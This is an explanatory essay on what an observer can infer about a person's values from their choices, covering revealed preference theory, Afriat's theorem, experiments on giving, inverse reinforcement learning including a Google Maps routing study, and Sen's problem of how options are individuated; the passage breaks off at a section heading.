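# Inferring Values from Observed Decisions: What an Outside Observer Can and Cannot Learn

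## What does it mean to define values by decisions?

Inferring values from decisions means working out what a person cares about from what they choose. Economists do it when they estimate what commuters would pay for a shorter journey, historians do it when they infer a king's priorities from his account books, and most people do it daily with colleagues and relatives. Computer scientists do it with inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a decision-maker's goals from behaviour over time. In all these cases, choices are treated as evidence of the person's values, which are something separate. A bolder proposal is that a person's values are the pattern in their choices, so an observer who knew the whole pattern would have nothing left to learn about those values.

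Defining values by decisions is appealing largely because decisions are public. Two people might argue for years about whether a man is kind, but they can check bank records to see whether he paid his sister's rent. If kindness were a pattern in such acts, records of them could in principle settle the argument.

### What the observer sees and does not see

Suppose a woman receives 100 dollars on the first of every month and divides it, in whole dollars, between herself and a charity that treats children with malaria. In most months she gives 30 dollars, but she gives 40 when a sponsor doubles every gift. An observer has a complete record of the amounts, the dates, the months in which the sponsor took part, and whether anyone was in the room with her. The observer cannot tell from this record whether she felt pity or pride, what she believes the charity does with the money, or whether she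 noticed the sponsor's offer.

An *option* is one of the things she can choose, under some description, such as "keep 70, give 30". The *menu* is the set of options open to her in one decision, here the 101 possible divisions. A *choice*, or decision, is her taking one option from the menu at a particular time. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, and writers dispute whether it is a pattern in her choices or a state of her mind. A *revealed preference* is one that an economist ascribes to her because she took one option while another was available. A *value* is something she cares about in a way that can guide many different decisions, so it is broader than a preference. Concern for sick children might show in her gifts, her vote and the job she takes, whereas her ranking of "keep 70, give 30" above "keep 100, give 0" concerns only those two options.

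The word *utility* has changed its meaning, which causes much confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists once largely agreed that the pursuit of pleasure motivates decisions and that differences in the amount of pleasure strongly influence them. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticised this view on methodological grounds, and the concept of preference became more important. In the later sense, a utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options. If the woman prefers giving 30 dollars to giving nothing, the function assigns the 30-dollar option the higher number, whether or not she enjoys it more.

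People's choices can change when their beliefs do, even if their values stay the same. Suppose she gives nothing in March because she has read, wrongly, that the charity's director stole the funds. She may care about the children exactly as much as she did in February. *Beware Value Talk*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, says that decisions depend on both what people want and what they believe about everything else. It also claims that, for the vast majority of decisions, people already have a good rough idea of what they value and spend their effort on finding out the facts. If that is right, an observer should expect many of the month-to-month changes in a person's choices to reflect changes in belief.

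### The argument in four steps

The proposal can take the form of a short argument.

1. Valuing is deciding between alternatives.
2. An observer can see a person's decisions.
3. The observer and the person share a definition of the alternatives.
4. The observer can therefore define the person's values as regularities in those decisions.

Most of the philosophical commitment is in premise 1, which rules out values that could never affect a decision. Suppose a man sincerely says he cares about malaria and feels a pang whenever he reads about it. If this would not change any decision he could ever face, then by premise 1 he does not value curing malaria. Some readers will welcome this conclusion and others will find it plainly false, depending largely on what they mean by "valuing".

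Premise 2 looks safe, but strictly speaking, an observer sees only conduct. A transfer of 30 dollars counts as a decision only in relation to the other transfers the woman could have made. If her bank sends the money automatically, the monthly record may reflect one decision she made years ago and has since forgotten.

The third premise lets the observer count repeated choices. No two months are exactly alike, so saying "she usually gives 30" assumes that her January and February gifts are the same option, chosen twice. The observer and the person also have to share a definition of the options, because she may see them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she intends to burn it, build a shelter or make a sculpture. An observer who lists the options only as "wood" and "bricks"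 will see her ranking reverse for no visible reason.

The main objection also applies here. If the two parties must agree on the alternatives beforehand, the observer has fixed the categories before seeing any decisions, and will record whatever the woman cares about as an amount of one category or another. Suppose she gives because she promised her dying mother that she would. The observer has a category for the woman herself and one for the charity, but none for promises, and so records her faithfulness to the promise as generosity.

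The step to the conclusion also needs care, because "regularities in those decisions" has two readings. It may mean regularities in the decisions she has actually made. The observer can see all of those, but on this reading she has no values concerning menus she has never faced, and a woman who loses her income stops valuing the children's health on the day she stops giving. Or it may mean regularities in what she would decide across all possible menus. That fits ordinary speech far better, since people do think a poor woman can care about a charity she cannot afford to support. But the observer then sees only a small sample of the pattern and has to infer the rest, which defining values in terms of public events was supposed to make unnecessary.

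### Three strengths of the view

People who say that choices show values may be making any of three claims, and an argument against one often does not apply to another.

The most ambitious claim is that choices *constitute* values, so that having a value is nothing more than deciding in a certain pattern. Suppose two women give identical sums every month, one out of concern for the children and the other for the sake of her reputation. A defender of the claim will ask what happens when the gifts are anonymous. If only the second woman stops giving, the two never had the same pattern, and the observer had not seen enough of their choices to tell. If they would choose alike from every possible set of options, even in secret, the defender will say that they value the same things. The opponent replies that the women could still have different motives, and that motives are part of what we want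 to know when we ask about values. Observing more choices could not settle this dispute, because both sides already agree about what the women would choose.

A more modest claim is that choices are *sufficient evidence* of values. On this view, a value may well be a state of mind or a process in the brain, but a complete record of decisions would identify it. Unlike the constitutive claim, this one can be proved or disproved. An example of two different sets of values that would lead to the same decisions on every menu would refute it.

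Almost everyone agrees that choices are some evidence of values. If the woman gives a charity 30 dollars a month for ten years, it is less likely that she is indifferent to its work. An observer who treats choices only as evidence can combine her donation record with what she says, general knowledge about people, or any other available information, but must explain how much weight each deserves.

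### Perry's interests and Dewey's valuings

The idea that value is a matter of observable conduct is older than most of the economics that now relies on it. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry was working on the problem by 1914, when he published *The Definition of Value*. He gave his mature answer in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, the opening chapter of his book *Realms of Value* (1954). A thing has value, he proposed, when it is the object of an interest, whatever that interest is. An interest is "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome". Peace is an object of interest when people do things because they believe those things will bring it about or prevent it. In the same way, the woman gives because she expects her gift to help sick children recover, so their recovery has value.

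Perry thought "value" had far too many existing meanings for him to claim he had discovered what everybody means by it. He offered his definition as a preferred one, which had to pass tests of wording, logical coherence and fit with the facts of human life. Several of his replies to critics bear directly on the four-step argument.

A critic might object that a drug is not good merely because an addict craves it, so value must depend on *good* interests, which makes the definition circular. Perry answered that the craving does give the drug value, but that the craving itself can have negative value given the person's other interests, such as health, and one valuation may overrule the other. He replied that the same thing can be called both good and bad without contradiction once the speaker specifies whose interest, or which interest, is meant. He also denied that an observer has to share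 an interest to recognise the value. If I see that someone else loves a thing, the definition obliges me to call it good, and the evidence is an observable fact like any other in life or history.

That last reply is close to premise 2, but Perry's definition gives the observer less than it first appears to, because an interest depends partly on expectation. The observer can see the woman hand over 30 dollars, but that action counts as an interest in the children's recovery only if she did it because she expected it to help. Perry also counts liking and hoping as interests, and a person can hope for peace without having a menu of options. He warned that "to value" can mean either caring for something, and so giving it value, or judging that it has value, an ambiguity he considered disastrous. Premise 1 is plausible for caring but much less so for judging, since a man may judge that opera is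 a great art and never choose to attend.

John Dewey drew a similar distinction and built a theory on it. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that to value means primarily to prize something and secondarily to appraise it, or judge its value compared with something else. Three years earlier, in *The Problem of Values* (1913), he had insisted that tying values to a living creature with desires and aversions differs from tying them to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* describes his "valuings" as attitudes for or against things that involve tendencies to act, with more stress on movement than on feeling. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he moved to a more thoroughly behaviourist position and questioned whether valuing needs an inner emotional side. He judged how much people value an end by the care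 they take over the means to it, whatever they say about how precious it is.

For Dewey, the simplest valuings require no thought, as when an infant turns towards a human voice or swats at a fly. Appraisal begins when acting on habit causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a woman who gets stomach aches from ice cream and learns that she cannot digest lactose. She imagines the alternatives (pills, a lactose-free brand, giving up ice cream), considers how she would like the consequences of each, and chooses the lactose-free brand. Her judgement leads to a new valuing, and she tests the judgement by eating the lactose-free ice cream and seeing whether she is satisfied.

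Dewey is often treated as a convenient forerunner of the view that values are patterns in choice, but in his account the first two premises are hard to satisfy together. The valuing that an observer can most easily see, such as an infant's swat, is hardly a decision between alternatives, while the valuing that most resembles a decision depends on a rehearsal of consequences that the observer can't see. In his example, a newborn at first cries from hunger with no purpose. Later, having noticed that crying brings food, it cries in order to get fed, and only then does it act on a desire. The two cries may sound the same, so an observer would have little hope of telling them apart without following the baby over time and seeing whether the crying changes when it no longer brings food.

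Dewey's theory also implies that values can change. If the woman with the 100 dollars studies the charity's results and raises her monthly gift to 50 dollars, an observer who defines values by regularities must decide whether she has acquired a new value or applied an old one to new information. The change in her giving is equally consistent with both.

### Preferences after decisions, values before them

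A more recent version of the argument appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In early 2020 Gordon Worley added two posts to a sequence called *Formal Alignment*. In the earlier one, he proposed that some process in a person generates decisions, and that preferences are statistical regularities in those decisions, or more exactly probability distributions over them. This reverses the usual view that preferences cause decisions, so that the woman gives because she prefers giving. In Worley's account, her preference would be a set of facts such as "the probability that she gives at least 30 dollars, on the ordinary menu, is 0.9". An observer can use such a fact to predict her next gift, but the fact doesn't cause the gift. Preferences about preferences are then distributions over these distributions.

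Worley's main reason was that animals make decisions without being aware of having preferences, so preferences cannot be what produces the decisions. Worley allowed an exception for when a person notices patterns in her own decisions and takes them into account. The woman, for example, might see from her bank statements that she usually gives 30 dollars and resolve to keep doing so. Worley anticipated the objection that this was revealed preference in more detail, and partly accepted it, but argued that the approach let a theorist describe the pattern accurately without requiring it to be rational, and look separately for whatever generates it.

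Two months later, in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley (2020) shifted the emphasis to what generates decisions, modelling values as the *inputs* to the decision process, which then produces behaviour and preferences. Worley's best guess was that these inputs are valence, roughly the goodness or badness that attaches to an experience, and he explained valence by the brain's tendency to minimise errors in its predictions. Preferences still result from decisions in this model, so the observer of the monthly gifts can define the woman's preferences but has not yet identified the values that went into her decisions.

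The readers who replied did not accept this arrangement as it stood. Charlie Steiner objected that Worley had mixed two levels of description. He argued that preferences are patterns people use to model decisions at a higher level, so they come neither before nor after decisions, much as a traffic jam does not come after the cars that make it up. Steiner granted that the brain plausibly computes something like a single currency of valence, but denied that this is what anyone means by "values", a word he placed at the higher level with "taste" and "preference". He also observed that causing events is not enough to count as acting. Describing someone as acting requires the idea that she could have done something else, and that idea comes from the describer's model of an agent, not from the physics. This also counts against premise 2, because an observer who records decisions has already supplied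 the set of options.

Worley conceded that Steiner was probably right about the causal order, but maintained that a description in terms of taste and preference is not enough and that the behaviour of neurons also matters. The concession seems correct, and it makes the claim that preferences come "after" decisions much less striking. But it does not restore the constitutive claim, because one can agree that a preference is a pattern and still ask whether a value is one.

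Rohin Shah agreed that people are confused about human values but doubted that anyone must clear up the confusion to judge whether another agent's values are acceptable. He thinks his friends are more or less aligned with him, although they are confused about values too. He bases this judgment on their behaviour, but also on evolutionary psychology and on imagining how he would act in their place. Worley took this as evidence that behaviour yields no verdict on values without further assumptions, and argued that even the additional evidence leaves a gap that a powerful optimiser would exploit. Shah answered that Worley was asserting the size of that gap without arguing for it. He also doubted that the source of a thing is easier to model than the thing itself, since he finds it much easier to predict people than to predict evolution.

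Worley agreed that modelling the source is harder but argued for attempting it anyway because some preferences are latent. They don't appear in the record because the occasion for them has never arisen. The woman, for example, has never had to choose between the malaria charity and her sister's medical bills. An observer who knows only the pattern of her gifts must guess what she would do or wait until she has to choose, but someone who understood how she makes decisions might be able to predict her choice.

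## How do choices yield a ranking?

Seeing a person choose from some menus helps an observer predict what they would choose from others. Suppose a man buys a bag of apples for 5 dollars on a day when a bag of pears costs 4. He could have bought the pears and kept a dollar, so he presumably likes the apples better. If he buys the pears on a day when the apples are cheaper, either his tastes have changed or he never had a fixed ranking of the two. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer behaviour on such comparisons, and later economists worked out exactly when a record of purchases fits a single ranking.

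### Samuelson's idea

Economists of the 1930s had mostly rejected or ignored the old notion of utility, but they still explained demand with indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally. They assumed that these curves had a convenient shape. Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe in that shape, other than that it led to plausible patterns of demand. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". In passages that Wong quotes in *New theory*, Samuelson claimed that three postulates were enough to found a theory of the consumer, and that this theory included all the elements of the older analysis.

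The mathematics works whether or not one accepts the constitutive claim, that there is nothing to a preference beyond the choices. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes the common picture of the young Samuelson as a behaviourist who wanted to free economics from utility. Moscati argues that by about the middle of 1938 Samuelson had come to advocate *ordinal* utility, in which a score of 10 ranks above a score of 5 but does not mean that the person likes the thing twice as much.

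Samuelson's central postulate, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who takes A when B is available never takes B when A is available. This isn't enough to recover a utility function, though Samuelson thought it was. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. She has never reversed a choice between two drinks, yet no ranking fits all three choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker fixed this with the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

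Most later work uses a version that also allows ties, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states it in terms of cost. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. It is strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. GARP forbids any sequence in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

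The strict comparison depends on assuming that more is better. If the man could have bought the pears and had money left over, he could have had the pears plus a little more of everything. He passed that up for the apples, so the apples must rank above the pears alone. Without some such assumption, the observer learns nothing. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number, which describes a person who is indifferent between them all, fits every possible record.

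### Two menus and a cycle

In a smaller version of the charity example, the woman keeps k dollars and the charity receives g dollars. In January she has 10 dollars, and each dollar the charity receives costs her a dollar, so her menu is every combination with k + g at most 10. She picks (6, 4), keeping 6 and giving 4. In February she has 14 dollars, but the bank now takes a dollar in fees for every dollar it passes on, so her menu is every combination with k + 2g at most 14.

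In February she might pick (4, 5) or (8, 3). Each uses up her 14 dollars.

| Combination | Cost in January (she has 10) | Cost in February (she has 14) |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 10 | 14 |
| (4, 5) | 9 | 14 |
| (8, 3) | 11 | 14 |

If she picks (4, 5) in February, her choices form a cycle. She could also have afforded (6, 4) that month, so (4, 5) ranks at least as high as (6, 4). But in January (4, 5) would have cost only 9 dollars, so she could have afforded (4.5, 5.5), which has more of both. She took (6, 4) instead, so (6, 4) ranks strictly above (4, 5). No utility function that increases with money kept and money given can satisfy both conditions.

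Picking (8, 3) in February is consistent with her January choice of (6, 4). She could have afforded (6, 4) in February, so (8, 3) ranks at least as high. In January (8, 3) would have cost 11 dollars, more than she had, so her choice that month gives the observer no reason to rank (6, 4) above it.

### Afriat's theorem

Someone who maximises an increasing utility function will satisfy GARP, because a violation would require some bundle to have higher utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse, that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function explains every purchase in it.

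The proof turns on a set of inequalities. Number the occasions, and let x_t be the bundle the person bought on occasion t and p_t the prices she faced, so that p_t·x is what any bundle x would have cost then. Afriat's theorem is that the record satisfies GARP exactly when one can find numbers u_t, and strictly positive numbers λ_t, such that for every pair of occasions s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

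Here u_t is a score for the bundle she bought on occasion t, and λ_t converts dollars into points of score. The bracket is the extra amount the bundle from occasion s would have cost her on occasion t. If that bundle would have been cheaper, the bracket is negative, and the bundle must have a lower score than the one she bought.

With (6, 4) in January and (4, 5) in February, the inequalities are

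u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁(9 − 10) = u₁ − λ₁

u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂(14 − 14) = u₂.

Together they require u₁ ≤ u₁ − λ₁, which is impossible because λ₁ is positive. If she picks (8, 3) in February instead, the lower inequality stays the same and the upper one becomes

u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁(11 − 10) = u₁ + λ₁.

This is easy to satisfy. Take u₁ = 10, u₂ = 11 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

These numbers also supply the utility function. For each occasion, write down the expression u_t + λ_t(p_t·x − p_t·x_t), and give each bundle x the smallest of the results. For the woman who picks (8, 3), this yields

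U(k, g) = the smaller of k + g and k + 2g − 3.

The function gives (6, 4) a score of 10. Nothing on the January menu can score higher, because k + g is at most 10 there. The function gives (8, 3) a score of 11, and nothing on the February menu can score higher, because k + 2g − 3 is at most 11 there. Each of her choices therefore maximises U on its menu.

The same reasoning works for any record. The inequalities guarantee that x_t, the bundle chosen on occasion t, scores exactly u_t. Any other bundle she could have afforded on that occasion cost no more than x_t, so its expression for occasion t is at most u_t. Its score is the smallest of its expressions, so the score can't exceed u_t either. The harder part is proving that suitable numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues prove this by defining the numbers one after another, each in terms of the earlier ones.

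Checking the inequalities for a large record is a routine linear programming problem. The resulting function is also continuous and *concave*, meaning roughly that a mixture of two bundles scores at least as high as the corresponding average of their scores. Assuming these properties rules out no further records, since any record that fits a ranking in which a little more of something is always better also fits a function with these properties. Other economists have extended the theorem to infinitely long records and to prices that change with the quantity bought.

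The ranking also limits what the woman can do next if she remains consistent. Suppose that in March she has 12 dollars and each dollar given costs her 1.50. She can afford (6, 4), which costs exactly 12. If she gave 5, she could keep at most 4.50. In January that combination would have cost 9.50, less than the (6, 4) she took, so her choices would again form a cycle. The same holds for any gift above 4. The observer can therefore predict from two earlier choices that she will give at most 4 dollars in March. The function U predicts exactly 3, but some other functions that fit the record equally well predict 4.

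### Do people give consistently?

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether real generosity has this structure. They asked 176 students from intermediate and upper-level economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A token might be worth 1 point if the student kept it and 2 points to the other person if she gave it away, or the reverse. Depending on the decision, a student had to give up between a quarter of a point and 4 points to give the other person one. Each point was worth 10 cents. Students made eight such decisions in four of the five sessions and eleven in the fifth. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and carried it out, so any decision could be for real money.

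Students gave away 23 percent of their tokens on average when a token was worth the same to both people, very close to what earlier experiments had found. They also responded to price. With 40 tokens to divide, they passed on an average of 8.0 when each token was worth three times as much to themselves as to the other person, and 12.8 when it was worth three times as much to the other person. Eckel (2021), reviewing the experiment in *Giving according to GARP*, credits it with establishing that transfers to others respond to price and endowment much as ordinary purchases do.

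Eighteen of the 176 students violated at least one of the axioms, but most did so only slightly. Andreoni and Miller used Afriat's index, which measures how far a person's budgets would have to shrink before the violations disappeared. A value of 1 means hardly at all, and 0.9 means by a tenth. Only three students fell below 0.95, a threshold Andreoni and Miller took from Hal Varian, so they reported that over 98 percent were consistent. For fourteen of the eighteen, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation of GARP. The woman who picked (6, 4) and (4, 5) belongs with these fourteen, because her choices would have fitted an increasing utility function if she had given one cent more in January.

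Passing a consistency test means little if almost anyone would pass it. Andreoni and Miller therefore simulated 50,000 people who chose at random along each budget line. On the eight budgets, 78.1 percent violated all three axioms, and on the eleven budgets 94.7 percent did. In a harder comparison, they drew each simulated choice from those that real students had made on that budget, so the amounts were realistic but each simulated person's choices were unrelated to one another. About 76 percent of these simulated people had violations on eight budgets and 86 percent on eleven. So the real students weren't consistent just because the test was easy, though eight or eleven decisions in one sitting are a small sample of anyone's conduct.

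The students were consistent in different ways. Forty kept everything every time, which fits a utility function containing only their own payoff. Twenty-five always gave both people equal payoffs, as if they cared only about the smaller payoff. Eleven gave each token to whoever would get more from it, as if they cared about the total payoff. These 76 students, 43 percent of the sample, each fitted one of three simple functions exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the others to the nearest function. This classed 47 percent of all students as selfish, 30 percent as equalising and 22 percent as maximising the total.

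For the students who fitted only approximately, they estimated a more flexible function for each group:

U = [a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where s is the student's own payoff and o the other person's. The number a is the weight on oneself, and ρ governs how much an unequal split matters. At ρ = 1 only the weighted sum counts, and as ρ becomes very negative only the smaller payoff does. The weakly selfish group had a = 0.76 and ρ = 0.62, while the weakly equalising group had a = 0.65 and ρ = −0.35. Two numbers thus stand in for hundreds of decisions.

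Andreoni and Miller combined the groups in proportion to their size to predict average giving in other laboratories' experiments, and came close to most of the results they compared. They left out two studies with a "double blind" procedure, in which people gave only 9.2 and 15 percent, because the procedure seemed to change the situation too much. They also applied the estimates to one of their earlier experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The observed rate of cooperation, 20 percent, fell within the predicted range of 6.25 to 22.4 percent, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support.

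Andreoni and Miller also tested the assumption that more is better. In the fifth session, they gave 34 students fixed divisions of tokens and let them set the value of a token, for both people at once, anywhere from 0 to 10 cents. Anyone who likes more money for herself and doesn't mind more for the other person should always choose 10 cents. Eight students, 23 percent, sometimes chose less, mostly when the other person stood to get far more than they did. They gave up money to reduce the other person's winnings. Four of the eight still made choices that fitted a well-behaved ranking without the assumption, so an observer who insisted on it would have mistaken their jealousy for inconsistency.

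### From choice frequencies to weights

Under GARP, every choice counts as exact, so one careless purchase can rule out every increasing utility function. Most people don't always choose the same thing from the same menu, so most applied work predicts the probability of each choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the apparent randomness to circumstances that the person sees and the observer doesn't. Given those circumstances, she may always choose what is best for her at that moment.

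To turn this into a formula, let V_A be the part of option A's appeal that depends on features the observer has recorded, and let ε_A stand for everything else that affects the choice at that moment. Define V_B and ε_B in the same way for option B. The person picks A if V_A + ε_A is greater than V_B + ε_B, or in other words if

ε_B < ε_A + d, where d = V_A − V_B.

Economists commonly assume that ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Suppose ε_A has taken some particular value, and write z for exp(−ε_A). Then the probability that ε_B is below ε_A + d is exp(−z·exp(−d)). Under the same assumption, z has the probability density exp(−z) on the positive numbers. Averaging over all its values gives

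P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z)·exp(−z·exp(−d)) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)),

which is the same as exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)). This is the *logit* formula. If the options are equally appealing, d is 0 and the probability is one half. As A improves, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Running the formula backwards turns a frequency into a difference in appeal:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = V_A − V_B.

Suppose the woman can send each gift through either of two services, at the same cost to her. Service A passes on 2 dollars more to the charity, and the services are otherwise alike as far as the observer knows. She uses A for 75 of 100 gifts. The difference in appeal is ln(75/25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Dividing by the 2 extra dollars gives a weight of about 0.55 on each dollar reaching the charity. If A passed on 4 dollars more instead of 2, the model would predict that she uses it 90 percent of the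 time. A hundred choices give only a rough estimate of the weight, with a standard 95 percent interval from about 0.32 to 0.78.

The weight is more informative when compared with another weight. Suppose service A now takes 5 minutes longer than B, and she uses each service half the time. The extra 2 dollars and the extra 5 minutes must cancel out, so she treats a minute of her time as worth 40 cents to the charity. This exchange rate is more meaningful than the weight of 0.55, because the size of the weight also depends on how much the unrecorded circumstances vary. Someone who traded off minutes and dollars at the same rate, but whose unrecorded circumstances varied half as much, would have weights twice as large.

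With many features and many choices, a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The observer can now estimate weights even when the choices form a cycle. The February choice of (4, 5) would count as somewhat improbable rather than impossible, and it would shift the estimated weights slightly. But the observer must now assume how the unrecorded influences behave, as well as which features to record.

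### Decisions in sequence

The logit formula above ignores how a choice affects later ones, but people often choose something now because of what it lets them do later. Suppose the woman has 10 dollars to give in May and knows that a sponsor will double every gift in June, so she waits and gives the money then. An observer who considers only May will see her choose 10 dollars for herself over 10 dollars for the charity and conclude that she cares little about it. If the observer also watches June and knows about the sponsor, he will conclude that she cares a lot about the charity.

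Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to such sequences. Rawat and Rust describe the framework it shares with the economists' version, *dynamic discrete choice*. At each moment the person is in some state s, which covers everything relevant about her situation, and takes an action a. The action brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and changes the probabilities of the states that might follow. A reward one period later counts for β times as much as a reward now, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The total appeal of an action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

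Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state).

If unrecorded influences follow the extreme value distribution as before, the probability of each action is again a logit, with Q in place of V:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions available in state s.

For the woman in May, let w be the reward for each dollar that reaches the charity, let β be 0.95, and suppose for simplicity that she gets nothing from holding the money and is certain to give it in June if she waits. Giving now has an appeal of 10w, and waiting has an appeal of 0.95 × 20w, or 19w. If she waits in 71 percent of such cases, the difference of 9w must equal ln(71/29), which is about 0.90, so w is about 0.1. Here the observer assumes that she knows about the sponsor.

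Realistic problems have far too many states to solve by hand, so a computer usually estimates the reward function in a loop. It starts with a guess and works out how someone with those rewards would behave. It then compares that behaviour with the record, adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference, and repeats the process. Each pass involves solving a full planning problem, so for a long time inverse reinforcement learning was practical only on a small scale.

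A program can copy a person's recorded behaviour directly, and for familiar situations that may be enough. A reward function inferred from that behaviour is more useful when the situation changes. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate by much, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. The simulations suggested that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. These forecasts are reliable only if the estimated preferences would stay the same under the new taxes.

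### Routes in Google Maps

Route choice offers a more direct check, because millions of people choose routes every day and an observer can compare predictions with what they did. A driver who takes a longer road to avoid a steep hill gives some evidence about how she weighs distance against hills. Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated travellers' preferences from the routes they took. They believe their paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, is the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting.

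The road network had about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and an action was a turn from one stretch to the next. The researchers used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for testing, all from a two-week period and with users' identities removed. Each stretch had features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Training raised the reward of stretches that people used more often than the current model predicted and lowered the reward of those they used less often. The largest model had 360 million adjustable numbers, including a separate one for each stretch.

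The researchers mainly compared the learned rewards with a method that looks for the fastest route and adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route. The hand-tuned method was right for 42.8 percent of car journeys worldwide and the learned rewards for 49.6 percent, a relative improvement of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and scooters, for which they had data only from some regions, the improvement was 24.1 percent. Many of the best model's wrong predictions still overlapped heavily with the real route.

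In nine test cities, the hand-tuned method matched 42.7 percent of car journeys. A learned model that only weighted the recorded features matched 45.5 percent, and the model that combined a neural network with a separate number for every stretch of road matched 50.3 percent. Older inverse reinforcement learning algorithms did nearly as well as the new one when they had the same kind of reward function. Better weights on general features therefore account for a modest part of the improvement, and learning about particular roads accounts for more of it.

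Some of the rewards the model learned for particular roads have little to do with anybody's values. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked one street as private property because it had a gate, which is never closed. The hand-tuned penalties sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the street anyway, and training gave the gated stretch a large positive reward that cancelled out the mistaken penalty. This reward improves the model's predictions, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer streets with gates. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences, and that different reward functions can produce the same routes.

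They also tested models trained in one region on journeys in another, and accuracy dropped, presumably because both tastes and roads differ between regions. Andreoni and Miller's estimates had a similar limit, since they fitted ordinary experiments on giving much better than double-blind ones.

Within such limits, the method does what its defenders need by condensing many past choices into a compact rule, either a ranking or a set of weights, that predicts further choices among options of the same kind. Even the route model's 360 million numbers are compact in this sense, because they yield a prediction for any pair of places on the network, including the vast majority between which nobody in the data had travelled.

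## Who decides what counts as the same option?

The woman kept 6 dollars and gave 4 in January, then kept 4 and gave 5 in February. Her choices formed a cycle only because the observer treated each combination as the same option in both months. But in February the bank charged a dollar in fees for every dollar it passed on. If she resents paying banks, giving 4 dollars may be a different option to her when the bank takes another 4. An observer who lists the two as different options finds no cycle, because the option she chose in January was not available in February.

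Every consistency test depends on a rule for when two options count as the same, which philosophers call a rule of *individuation*. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) points out that the usual conditions require someone who chooses certain options from some menus to choose, or not to choose, certain options from others. An observer can't check such a condition without recognising an option when it appears on another menu.

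### The last apple

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) gives the best-known example of the difficulty. A woman at a dinner table sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She can take nothing (x) or take the apple (y), and she politely takes nothing. If she could also have taken a second apple instead (z), she would have taken one of the two, quite possibly the one she left. In that case, she chooses x from the menu {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}.

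These choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she takes nothing from one menu and the apple from the other, although both menus offer both options. They also break Chernoff's condition, a weaker rule that adding items to a menu should never reverse a person's choice between two items already on it. No ranking of x, y and z fits both choices.

But her choices make sense by her own standards, because she thinks a polite guest doesn't take the last piece of fruit. A second apple lets her take one without emptying the basket. She treats taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options, while the observer has recorded both as "y". Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of a purely internal test "essentially confused".

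### Steak and frog's legs

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar case in 1957. A restaurant offers a customer steak or fish, and he orders fish. The waiter then says the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer changes his order to steak. He prefers a good steak to fish but doesn't trust a mediocre restaurant to cook one, and in his experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs.

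Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad steak 0 and fish 6. At first he thinks there is an even chance that the steak will be good, so ordering it is worth 5 on average and he prefers the fish. When he hears about the frog's legs, he raises the chance to 80 percent, so ordering the steak is now worth 8 on average and he prefers it, even though his tastes haven't changed.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this case from the apple case. The menu gives the customer information about the steak, but the steak's quality can be described without mentioning the menu. The woman at the dinner table already knows all she needs to about the apple, and "the last apple" makes sense only in relation to the rest of the basket. To describe the options as these two people see them, an observer would have to know what the customer believes about restaurants and what the woman considers rude,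 neither of which a video of the table would show.

### Too coarse or too fine

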